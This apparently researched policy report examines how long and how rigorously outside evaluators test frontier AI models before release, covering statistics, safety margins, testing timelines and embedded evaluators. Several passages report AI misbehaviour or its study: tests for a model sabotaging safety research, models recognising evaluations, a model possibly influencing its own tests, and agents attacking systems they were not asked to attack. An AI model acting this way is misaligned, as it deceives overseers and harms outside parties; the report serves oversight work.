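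The evaluator also has to say which set of questions the score describes. *New Report*, from NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on the broader set has wider error bars, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the broader set. An approver nearly always needs to know accuracy on the broader set, since attackers won't choose their targets from the test.

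Poor reporting can make the correction impossible. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the rate per prompt (probably between 0.33% and 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is what customers would experience.

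Kaur counts an expert attack as one trial, even if the specialist sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed against 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. An evaluator trying to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to cut the odds as much. If the campaign also appears to succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators should therefore try their methods on a model known to have the ability and on one known to lack it. Kaur found that laboratories often build the first kind of model but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability.

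### The cost of each mistake

An approver can mistakenly clear a dangerous model (a false clearance) or hold back an acceptable one (a false alarm). With a fixed number of attempts, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

Suppose a dangerous model would reach the utility's controls in 10% of attempts and an acceptable one in 2%. The evaluator makes 50 independent attempts and must choose how many successes to allow.

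| Successes allowed | Chance of clearing the dangerous model | Chance of refusing the acceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 64% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 2% |

Assume also that the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable before the test. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator should minimise the sum of their percentages, which means allowing two successes (11% + 8%). If a false clearance is ten times as bad as the other mistake, its percentage should be multiplied by ten before the two are added. The total is then 120 for allowing two successes, 60 for one and 69 for none, so the evaluator should allow only one.

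If clearing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as refusing an acceptable one, Kaur shows that the approver should clear a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. Even 50 straight failures leave those odds at about 1 to 71. Reaching the threshold would take 55 straight failures, which an acceptable model would manage only a third of the time. Running more attempts is more sensible. With 200, the evaluator could allow up to seven successes, which would clear about one dangerous model in 2,000 and refuse about 5% of acceptable ones.

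The pass mark depends as much on the starting odds that a model is dangerous as on how bad each kind of error would be. If only one in ten models like this were dangerous, an approver who weighs the two errors at a hundred to one could allow one success in 50. Developers and regulators may well disagree about those odds, and it is better for them to argue openly than to hide the figure in the choice of a pass mark.

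A conventional confidence level implies a judgment about how bad a catastrophe would be, though some officials will be uncomfortable making that judgment explicitly. Requiring the 95% upper bound to be below 10% would allow one success in 50 attempts. In this example, officials would set the same limit if they started from even odds and treated a missed danger as ten times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is probably much too low for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

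### Safety margins

A confidence bound allows for bad luck in the test, but not for a test that consistently underestimates the model. The approver needs a safety margin for that, acting at a level below the dangerous one. In the utility example, the tolerable crossing rate was 25% and the trigger was 10%, so the test could underestimate the real rate by a factor of 2.5 without causing a false clearance.

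Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

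One way to set the trigger is to take the time horizon officials consider dangerous, say 40 hours, and divide it by the gains expected after the evaluation. Suppose experience suggests that outsiders will eventually get 1.5 times as much out of a model as the evaluator did. The clearance also covers updates until the next full review, so the trigger must allow for those too. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the trend from late 2026, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The trigger should then be about 15 hours if the next review is in three months (40 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.8), and about eight hours if it is in six. More frequent reviews allow a smaller margin, and so cause fewer false alarms.

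Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework that uses the same idea. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and may test more often or change the alert level if progress outpaces its safety buffer. They gave the framework only half marks on elicitation because the company doesn't justify its claim to match the efforts of real attackers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it. Otherwise the evaluator learns that a model failed the hardest task but not how close it came.

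Past errors give some idea of how large a margin should be. When Williams and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release, most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. A margin of 2.5 would have been too small for some of those, and no reasonable margin would have covered the forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by a factor of 21. These forecasts were of misbehaviour in ordinary use, so errors in capability tests could be larger or smaller. Regulators should collect error figures for capability tests too.

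### Agreement between evaluators

A test is reliable if a second team would get the same result, and valid if the score predicts what happens in the world. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is reliable but not valid.

Question sets are fairly reliable. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on eight developers' models and compared its results with the reported scores. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of four points.

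Evaluators disagree more when they choose different tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's test suite, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In its technical paper, DeepSeek more modestly put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

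The two teams could agree on a score and still disagree about how capable the model is. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, with the model scoring 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. But on CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. Its overall score still depends on its decision to weight five fields equally, and a regulator worried only about hacking would want the cyber score by itself.

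Teams can also get different scores on the same test. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. Most of the important tests for dangerous capabilities involve this kind of work with tools, so the good agreement on GPQA is only limited evidence that teams would agree on those tests.

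Two evaluators could get the same score and still reach opposite verdicts if the threshold is vague. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* adds that experts should settle the threshold while they design the test, rather than debate it after seeing the results. A law could require evaluators to record the tasks, budget, number of attempts and pass mark before they receive the model.

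### Whether scores predict harm

There is much less evidence on validity. NIST warns that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. For example, accuracy on maths problems is not the same as mathematical reasoning. Researchers at Princeton University studied 14 frontier models over more than 500 benchmark runs. Their preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and real-world performance.

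The best public evidence on how much a test result proves about dangerous capabilities is probably the 2025 laboratory trial, in which models helped novices less than their virology scores might suggest. Two teams could measure the same virology score for a model and both be wrong about how much it would help a novice.

The OpenAI forecasts are a more direct check, because the researchers could compare them with what happened. Across 60 combinations of a release and a kind of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by ranking them roughly correctly. The same check isn't possible for catastrophic misuse, because there are too few catastrophes to compare with the forecasts.

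Test questions may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is expected, since ordinary users aren't attackers and a good attack test should look unusual. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the tests resemble them. Without some reason to think they do, evaluators can't use even a perfect score to set an upper limit on how often the model would cause harm in use.

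### What more testing days can improve

Extra days of testing are most useful for reducing random error. To halve a standard error, the evaluator needs four times as many independent attempts, which often takes only more computing time. In the utility example, going from 50 attempts to 200 turned a poor trade-off between the two kinds of mistake into a comfortable one.

But the evaluator soon runs out of new tasks. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 30 such tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about nine percentage points. Four attempts at each reduce it to 6.5 points, but more attempts can't bring it below 5.3. Using the same 120 attempts on 120 different tasks would reduce it to 4.6. A longer window helps only if the evaluator has those extra tasks or can build them in time.

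More days also help with elicitation, though nobody can predict by how much. The evaluator can check whether scores are still improving by plotting the best score against the days spent on prompts and tools. If the score rose from 2% to 6% in the final week, there is little reason to think it would have stopped there, and the evaluator should report the trend and widen the margin. A flat line is better evidence that the score has peaked, but the evaluator may have run out of ideas.

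Other uncertainties barely change during a review. More runs on a simulated network don't show how a real utility's staff would respond to an intruder, and more virology questions don't show whether a novice can keep cells alive. Testing also can't establish which tools people will build around the model next spring, or how many false alarms officials should accept to prevent one false clearance. An approver who is unsure mainly for these reasons gains very little from another month of testing, and would do better to refuse approval or to grant it with conditions, such as limited access and a date for the next test.

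## How long testing takes

Outside evaluators of recent frontier models have mostly had between three working days and three weeks to test them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

### Documented testing periods

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original documents.

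The table's figures for UK AISI's and Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card for that model. The September 2026 figures for METR and Trajectory Labs come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The other rows come from miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. A dash means these sources give no figure.

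| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Length of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 28 days before release | Three weeks |
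| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From 7 days before release | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | From 11 days before release | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two or three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days |
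| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 12 days before release | Preliminary tests only |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | – | About 74 hours |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None before release |

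Some conflicts between sources may come from counting days differently. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days and METR said it took three weeks, which is the same if OpenAI meant working days. Charnock and colleagues said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. UK AISI received an early version on a Monday and Anthropic released the model the following Monday, so the institute had five weekdays before launch day.

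The table can't show whether testing periods are getting shorter. miclchen left out the many models whose testing periods nobody disclosed, and some early models may have had long ones. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Testers could use successive versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before launch, though OpenAI didn't publish how long each tester had.

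Under voluntary arrangements, the developer also decides who gets access. UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days and Opus 4.6 for three working days. It later tested Mythos 5 but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and eWeek asked why.

### Days of access and days of work

An evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch has less than a week to test it, because those days include a weekend and the evaluator also has to connect its software to the model and write up the results early enough for the developer to use them. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. It had at most 28 days of access and did about three weeks of work. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, from one Thursday to the next, which included six weekdays.

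The number of people matters as much as the number of days. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5.1, which would take one person about two weeks or five people about two days. The testers sent more than 6,500 requests, or about 88 an hour, so software probably sent many of them. But according to Anthropic, the few approaches that made any progress took a lot of manual work, which is harder to speed up. Microsoft had more than 70 experts attack GPT-5 over several weeks, though it was OpenAI's largest investor and so not really independent.

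Evaluators with very little time have tested narrower questions. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 and tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It compared the model with two earlier ones and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the earlier models. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other route to harm. It added that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

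METR also used its ten business days with Mythos 5.1 for only a small number of tasks, and called the assessment preliminary.

### Why Apollo Research declined to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

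In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Good behaviour from such a model is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its testing should not be taken as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

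*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote when it should have been "a flashing alarm". That criticism of the presentation seems a little harsh, since Anthropic printed Apollo's statement and admitted the work was inconclusive. But Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint, without one of the outside assessments it had sought. An evaluator with the power to hold back a release could have asked for more time.

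In UK AISI's simulations, by contrast, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the two earlier models. Yet when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The model probably mentioned being evaluated at different rates with the two evaluators because they used different tests. If so, an evaluator may not know until the review has started whether its tests will work on the new model.

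Extra time would have helped Apollo only if it had been enough to design and run new experiments, so another weekend would have made little difference. An approver who receives no assessment should not treat its absence as a pass, because the evaluator has neither found a danger nor ruled one out.

### The standard of 20 business days

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise their internal and external evaluators enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

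The Code gives twenty days as an example, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe it as a requirement. The right period depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A developer could argue for less time when an evaluator repeats a familiar test, and an evaluator could argue for more when the test is new. Twenty days of testing would also be much less useful without adequate resources. The Code expects developers to provide enough computing power for long runs and reruns, enough staff, and engineers to fix faults that would lower the model's score.

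According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act is fairly vague about how developers should assess risks, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers can comply with the Act without following the Code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Signatories also don't need outside evaluators in two cases. First, the model may be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, it must pose no materially different danger, score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks (apart from small gains that don't increase the risk), and have no known differences that would make it riskier. A new frontier model is unlikely to qualify, because developers usually release one for its higher scores. Second, the developer may be unable to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a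 public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators have arrived at the same number. According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators of "substantially novel systems" often need "at least 20 business days" to complete every stage of the work, as quoted by miclchen. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of the forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. These organisations have an interest in longer reviews, but they also know better than most how long the work takes. Neither passage explains why the number is 20 instead of 15 or 30.

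Of the periods in the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 reached 20 business days, and only if it lasted until the release. METR's work took about 15 business days. These shorter periods don't show that anyone broke the Code, because the Code gives 20 days as an example and developers may have given other evaluators more time without publishing it. There is very little public experience with 20-day reviews, so any claim about what they would achieve is partly a guess.

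### A schedule for one review

In this example, a government evaluator is testing one model for one danger, such as the ability to get into a utility's control systems, and already has the tests. The durations below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

| Step | Working days | What must come first | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 | Delivery of the model | 3 |
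| First automated runs | 2 | Set-up | 5 |
| Expert probing | 5 | Set-up | 8 |
| Elicitation | 5 | First automated runs | 10 |
| Final automated runs | 2 | Elicitation | 12 |
| Analysis | 4 | Final runs and expert probing | 16 |
| Developer's reply | 3 | Analysis | 19 |
| Decision | 2 | Developer's reply | 21 |

During set-up, the evaluator connects its test software, checks that the filters are off and gives the model a few tasks with known results. Elicitation must follow the first runs, because the evaluator improves the prompts and tools in response to particular failures in those runs. The final runs use the best combination of prompts and tools the evaluator found. During the analysis, staff read the records for cheating, faults and near misses, and compare the result with the pass mark. Before officials decide, the developer can point out mistakes, such as a usage limit that cut off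 the longest runs.

The steps add up to 26 days, but the experts can work while other staff run the automated tests, so officials decide on day 21. The experts could start four days late without delaying the decision. Any other delay postpones the decision by the same amount. For example, if the developer takes two extra days to provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, officials decide on day 23.

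A new version of the model causes a worse delay. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day review, so that the evaluator clears a different model from the one the developer releases. If a new checkpoint arrives at the end of day 10, the evaluator can run the final tests on it with the old prompts and tools, which may no longer suit it. Repeating the first runs and the elicitation would be safer but would move the decision to day 28.

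When Anthropic tested successive versions of Opus 4.6, some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic counted the highest score that any version achieved. That is a sensible precaution, but an outside evaluator can include only the versions it has had time to test.

In this schedule, the evaluator finishes on day 16, and the developer and the officials need the last five days. The Code's 20 days cover designing, running and analysing tests, but not a regulator's decision. If the evaluator used all 20 and those last two steps still took five, the review would take 25 working days. That is 35 calendar days, too long for a 30-day review window.

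### Computing time and staff time

Automated runs take little calendar time because an evaluator can run many copies of a model at once. If the final test consists of 300 eight-hour runs, a single copy would need 100 days, while a hundred copies would finish in three rounds, or one day. In general, *n* runs of *L* hours on *c* copies take *L* × *n*/*c* hours, with *n*/*c* rounded up to a whole number, so the total is never shorter than one run.

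Staff still have to grade the results, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes per run. Five people who each grade for six hours a day would finish in two and a half days. Tripling the number of copies would save 16 hours of computing but no grading time. If the evaluator had to test for four dangers, with 300 runs each, the same five people would need ten days, which would delay the decision by more than a week unless the evaluator hired more graders.

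ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, has 869 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic reported results with limits of two hours and six hours per task. If a hundred copies of the model run in parallel, one pass through the tasks at the six-hour limit takes at most 54 hours. A person would need about 217 hours to read all the records at 15 minutes each. Anthropic had each tested model judge whether its own successful attacks used the intended flaw. A regulator would want people to check at least a sample of those verdicts.

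Running more copies of an AI investigator doesn't shorten testing when each round depends on the one before. In one audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched 20 AI investigators in parallel, pooled their findings, had a model propose 20 new directions and launched another 20 investigators. It repeated this about fifty times. With enough copies, Anthropic could have run all 1,000 or so investigations at once, but then none could have followed up on another's findings. If each round took an hour, the audit would take about two days, however many copies were available.

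Elicitation has the same limit. An evaluator might start a batch of eight-hour runs in the evening and study the failures the next day. Each improvement to the prompts or tools then takes one working day, so the five days in the schedule allow five improvements. Elicitation suffers most when officials shorten a review, because the evaluator can't use more computers to make up for the lost days.

Evaluators may also spread runs out on purpose. Anthropic ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, 15 times each in three batches. It ran the batches at different times to reduce the effect of conditions that change over time. If an evaluator does all the runs in one night, a slow network that night may affect the score.

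Staff in a hurry may also take risks with the tests. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". In principle, a misaligned model could have used this to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An outside evaluator with three days and a broken test would be tempted to do the same.

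### What 3, 14, 30 and 90 days allow

A three-day review window counted in calendar days contains at most three working days, and only one if it includes a weekend. In the schedule, that isn't enough to finish the first runs. An evaluator that has already tested the developer's previous model might connect in a few hours, run its existing tests overnight and read the most worrying records. It could catch a model that plainly exceeds a threshold, or answer one narrow question, as UK AISI did. It couldn't responsibly clear a powerful new model based on low scores, because it would have had time to improve the prompts only once or twice.

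An evaluator could fit a shortened schedule into the ten working days in a fortnight: two for set-up, one for first runs, two for elicitation, one for final runs, two for analysis, and one each for the developer's reply and the decision. That seems adequate for a small update to a model that has already had a full review, or for a model whose scores are far from any threshold. If the scores are close to a threshold, two rounds of elicitation leave a lot of doubt. The schedule also has no spare day for repairing a test. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

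A 30-day window contains between 20 and 22 weekdays, so the 21-day schedule only just fits, and a public holiday could push it over. Thirty days could support a real clearance if the evaluator has working tests, enough staff to test for every danger at once and a version of the model that doesn't change. It probably wouldn't have been enough for a review like Apollo's, because new experiments would have to be done in the same weeks as everything else and might not work.

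Ninety days contain 64 or 65 weekdays, about three times what the schedule needs. The evaluator could test a replacement checkpoint from the beginning, spend several weeks on new experiments, or run an uplift study with written plans if it had already recruited the volunteers. But UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so 90 days would not be enough to build and use a similar network. The 2025 laboratory trial ran from June to August, so repeating it would take up the whole window and leave no time to analyse the results.

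## Ways to shorten a review

The automated runs take only four of the 21 working days in the schedule. People spend the other 17 connecting software, improving prompts, reading records or replying to findings, so faster computers would save very little time. Most proposals for shorter reviews would have people do this work before the review period starts, skip it for low-risk models or give it to AI.

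### Testing an earlier checkpoint

An evaluator that gets a checkpoint a month before the final version can connect its software and find good prompts and tools in advance. It can then start testing the final version with those settings and look for differences from the checkpoint. This might halve the eight days of set-up and elicitation. Developers already share early versions with some testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

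The evaluator saves time on prompts and tools but not on runs, because it takes many runs to confirm that little has changed. Suppose the checkpoint crosses from the utility's office network to its control systems in 1 of 50 attempts, and the final version does so in 3 of 50. The final version may be three times as capable, or there may be no difference. Even if both models had a true success rate of 4%, their results would differ by at least two successes in about 43% of such comparisons. Results of 4 in 200 and 12 in 200 would be much stronger evidence of a real difference, because two models with that same 4% rate would differ by at least that much only about 6% of the time.

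Early results are most useful when they show a dangerous capability. If the checkpoint crosses half the time, the final version almost certainly exceeds the 10% trigger, and the evaluator can spend the window on the safeguards. A low score is much weaker evidence about the final version because training continues. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the industrial-control range that an earlier one had failed, so an evaluator shouldn't drop a danger from the review just because the checkpoint scored low.

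Early access can also reveal problems that a test of the final version would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident happened much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers such evaluations, but it is right about the timing.

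### Screening tests

A regulator could reserve full reviews for the models that need them. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more access the further a model advances on earlier ones. Evaluators might need only queries and minimal information for a minor update, but they would need some access to the model's internals for a significant jump in capability, and full access for a step change. The regulator would need a quick screening test to find out which of these groups a model belongs in.

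Suppose a developer submits 20 versions a year, and two of them would exceed a threshold in a full review. A screen takes two working days, and a full review takes 21. The flagging rates below are invented.

| Screen | Dangerous versions flagged | Other versions flagged | Full reviews a year | Working days of review a year | Dangerous versions missed by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 420 | – |
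| Lenient | 90% | 15% | 4.5 | 135 | One every 5 years |
| Strict | 99% | 50% | 11 | 271 | One every 50 years |

The lenient screen cuts the work by about two thirds and the strict one by about a third. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, the strict screen seems clearly better.

A regulator would struggle to show that a screen is as good as the strict one. If it gave full reviews to a random tenth of the versions that passed the lenient screen, it would find one that the screen had wrongly passed about every 50 years. It would learn faster by running the screen on models that had already failed a full review. But even if the screen flagged 29 out of 29, that would show only that it probably catches at least 90% of such models, and there may not be 29 to test. A regulator should therefore set the screen's trigger well below the one for the full review and accept many unnecessary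 full reviews.

A short, fixed screen is also easier for a developer to train for. The evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping the tasks secret and replacing some of them each time.

### A written safety argument

A developer can submit a safety case before it hands over the model. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evaluator reads it before the testing window opens and identifies the most important claims. If the developer argues that the model can't reach a utility's controls, the evaluator tests that claim first. If the developer concedes that the model can reach them but relies on a misuse filter, experts can start attacking the filter as soon as they have access.

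One argument can also cover several models. In its 2025 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its assessment applied to future models within a specified scope, as METR noted in its review. The evaluator might then need to check only that a new version falls within that scope.

But a weak argument can take more time than it saves. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An evaluator who discovered such a gap on the first day of a short window would have to gather the missing evidence in the time meant for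 testing.

METR published that review in May, about three months after the date of Anthropic's report. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October and 5 November. These dates don't show how many days METR worked, but they give little reason to think an outsider can check a long safety argument in a day or two. It would be sensible to require developers to submit the argument at least a month before they submit the model, and to reserve a few days to test for dangers the developer didn't discuss.

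### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who already worked inside the company would find all of this preparation easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. In an approval evaluation, such a team could have its tests running before the window opened and would know what had changed in the last weeks of training.

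Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. On 15 October, it reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), this access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

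Three weeks later, METR published its two assessments of automated research at Anthropic. METR wasn't deciding whether to approve a new model by a deadline, so neither assessment shows how many days embedding would save.

OpenAI has done less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the company announced a narrower pilot on 16 November, which NPR describes in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

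| Assessor | Length | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
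| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | – | Models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training | Works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce itself says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance.

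Two other limits matter more to a regulator. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they won't measure whether a model could help someone attack a utility. And Transluce's publication ban would cover any model still awaiting release. OpenAI has agreed that Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator would need the same access.

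Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. These are strong reasons not to let embedded evaluators decide whether to approve a model, but weaker reasons not to let them prepare the tests, provided that a government evaluator does the final runs and reads the records itself. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include such evaluators.

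### Automating the work with AI

AI can already speed up testing and sorting the records. In the earlier example, five people needed two and a half days to grade 300 runs. If an AI grader flags 40 runs as possible successes or cheating, and the same five people read only those and a random 60 of the remaining 260, they can finish in less than a day.

The evaluator still has to allow for successes the grader missed. If it missed 11 among those 260 runs, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Counting those 11 would raise the measured crossing rate by nearly four percentage points. That error is tolerable if the measured rate is 1% and the trigger is 10%, but at a measured rate of 7%, people should read every record. A grader from another developer would also be better, because one from the same developer may miss the same things as the model under test.

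AI is much less reliable at deciding what to test, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations. In Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, models also fell short of the group's staff standard on Epoch's own research tasks. Automatic grading can miss large differences between models. Hand grading in the same trial showed a large gap between two models that had scored about the same on automatically graded benchmarks.

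A model can still save time when its work falls short of a staff member's standard, as long as people can check and correct that work faster than they could do it themselves. For example, it might turn five simulated utility networks into 50 variants overnight, though the extra variants would add little if they all had the same weak route. People should still choose the step to test, judge whether the simulation resembles a real attack and investigate surprising failures. Epoch's tasks came from its own research, so models may do better or worse at building safety tests. A regulator could find out by giving new models some of its own past work every few months and marking the results by hand.

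### Testing at once or in turn

Governments can lose far more time by holding reviews one after another than they could save through automation. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, September 2026) covered a report that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described this as a matter of order, with the US review first.

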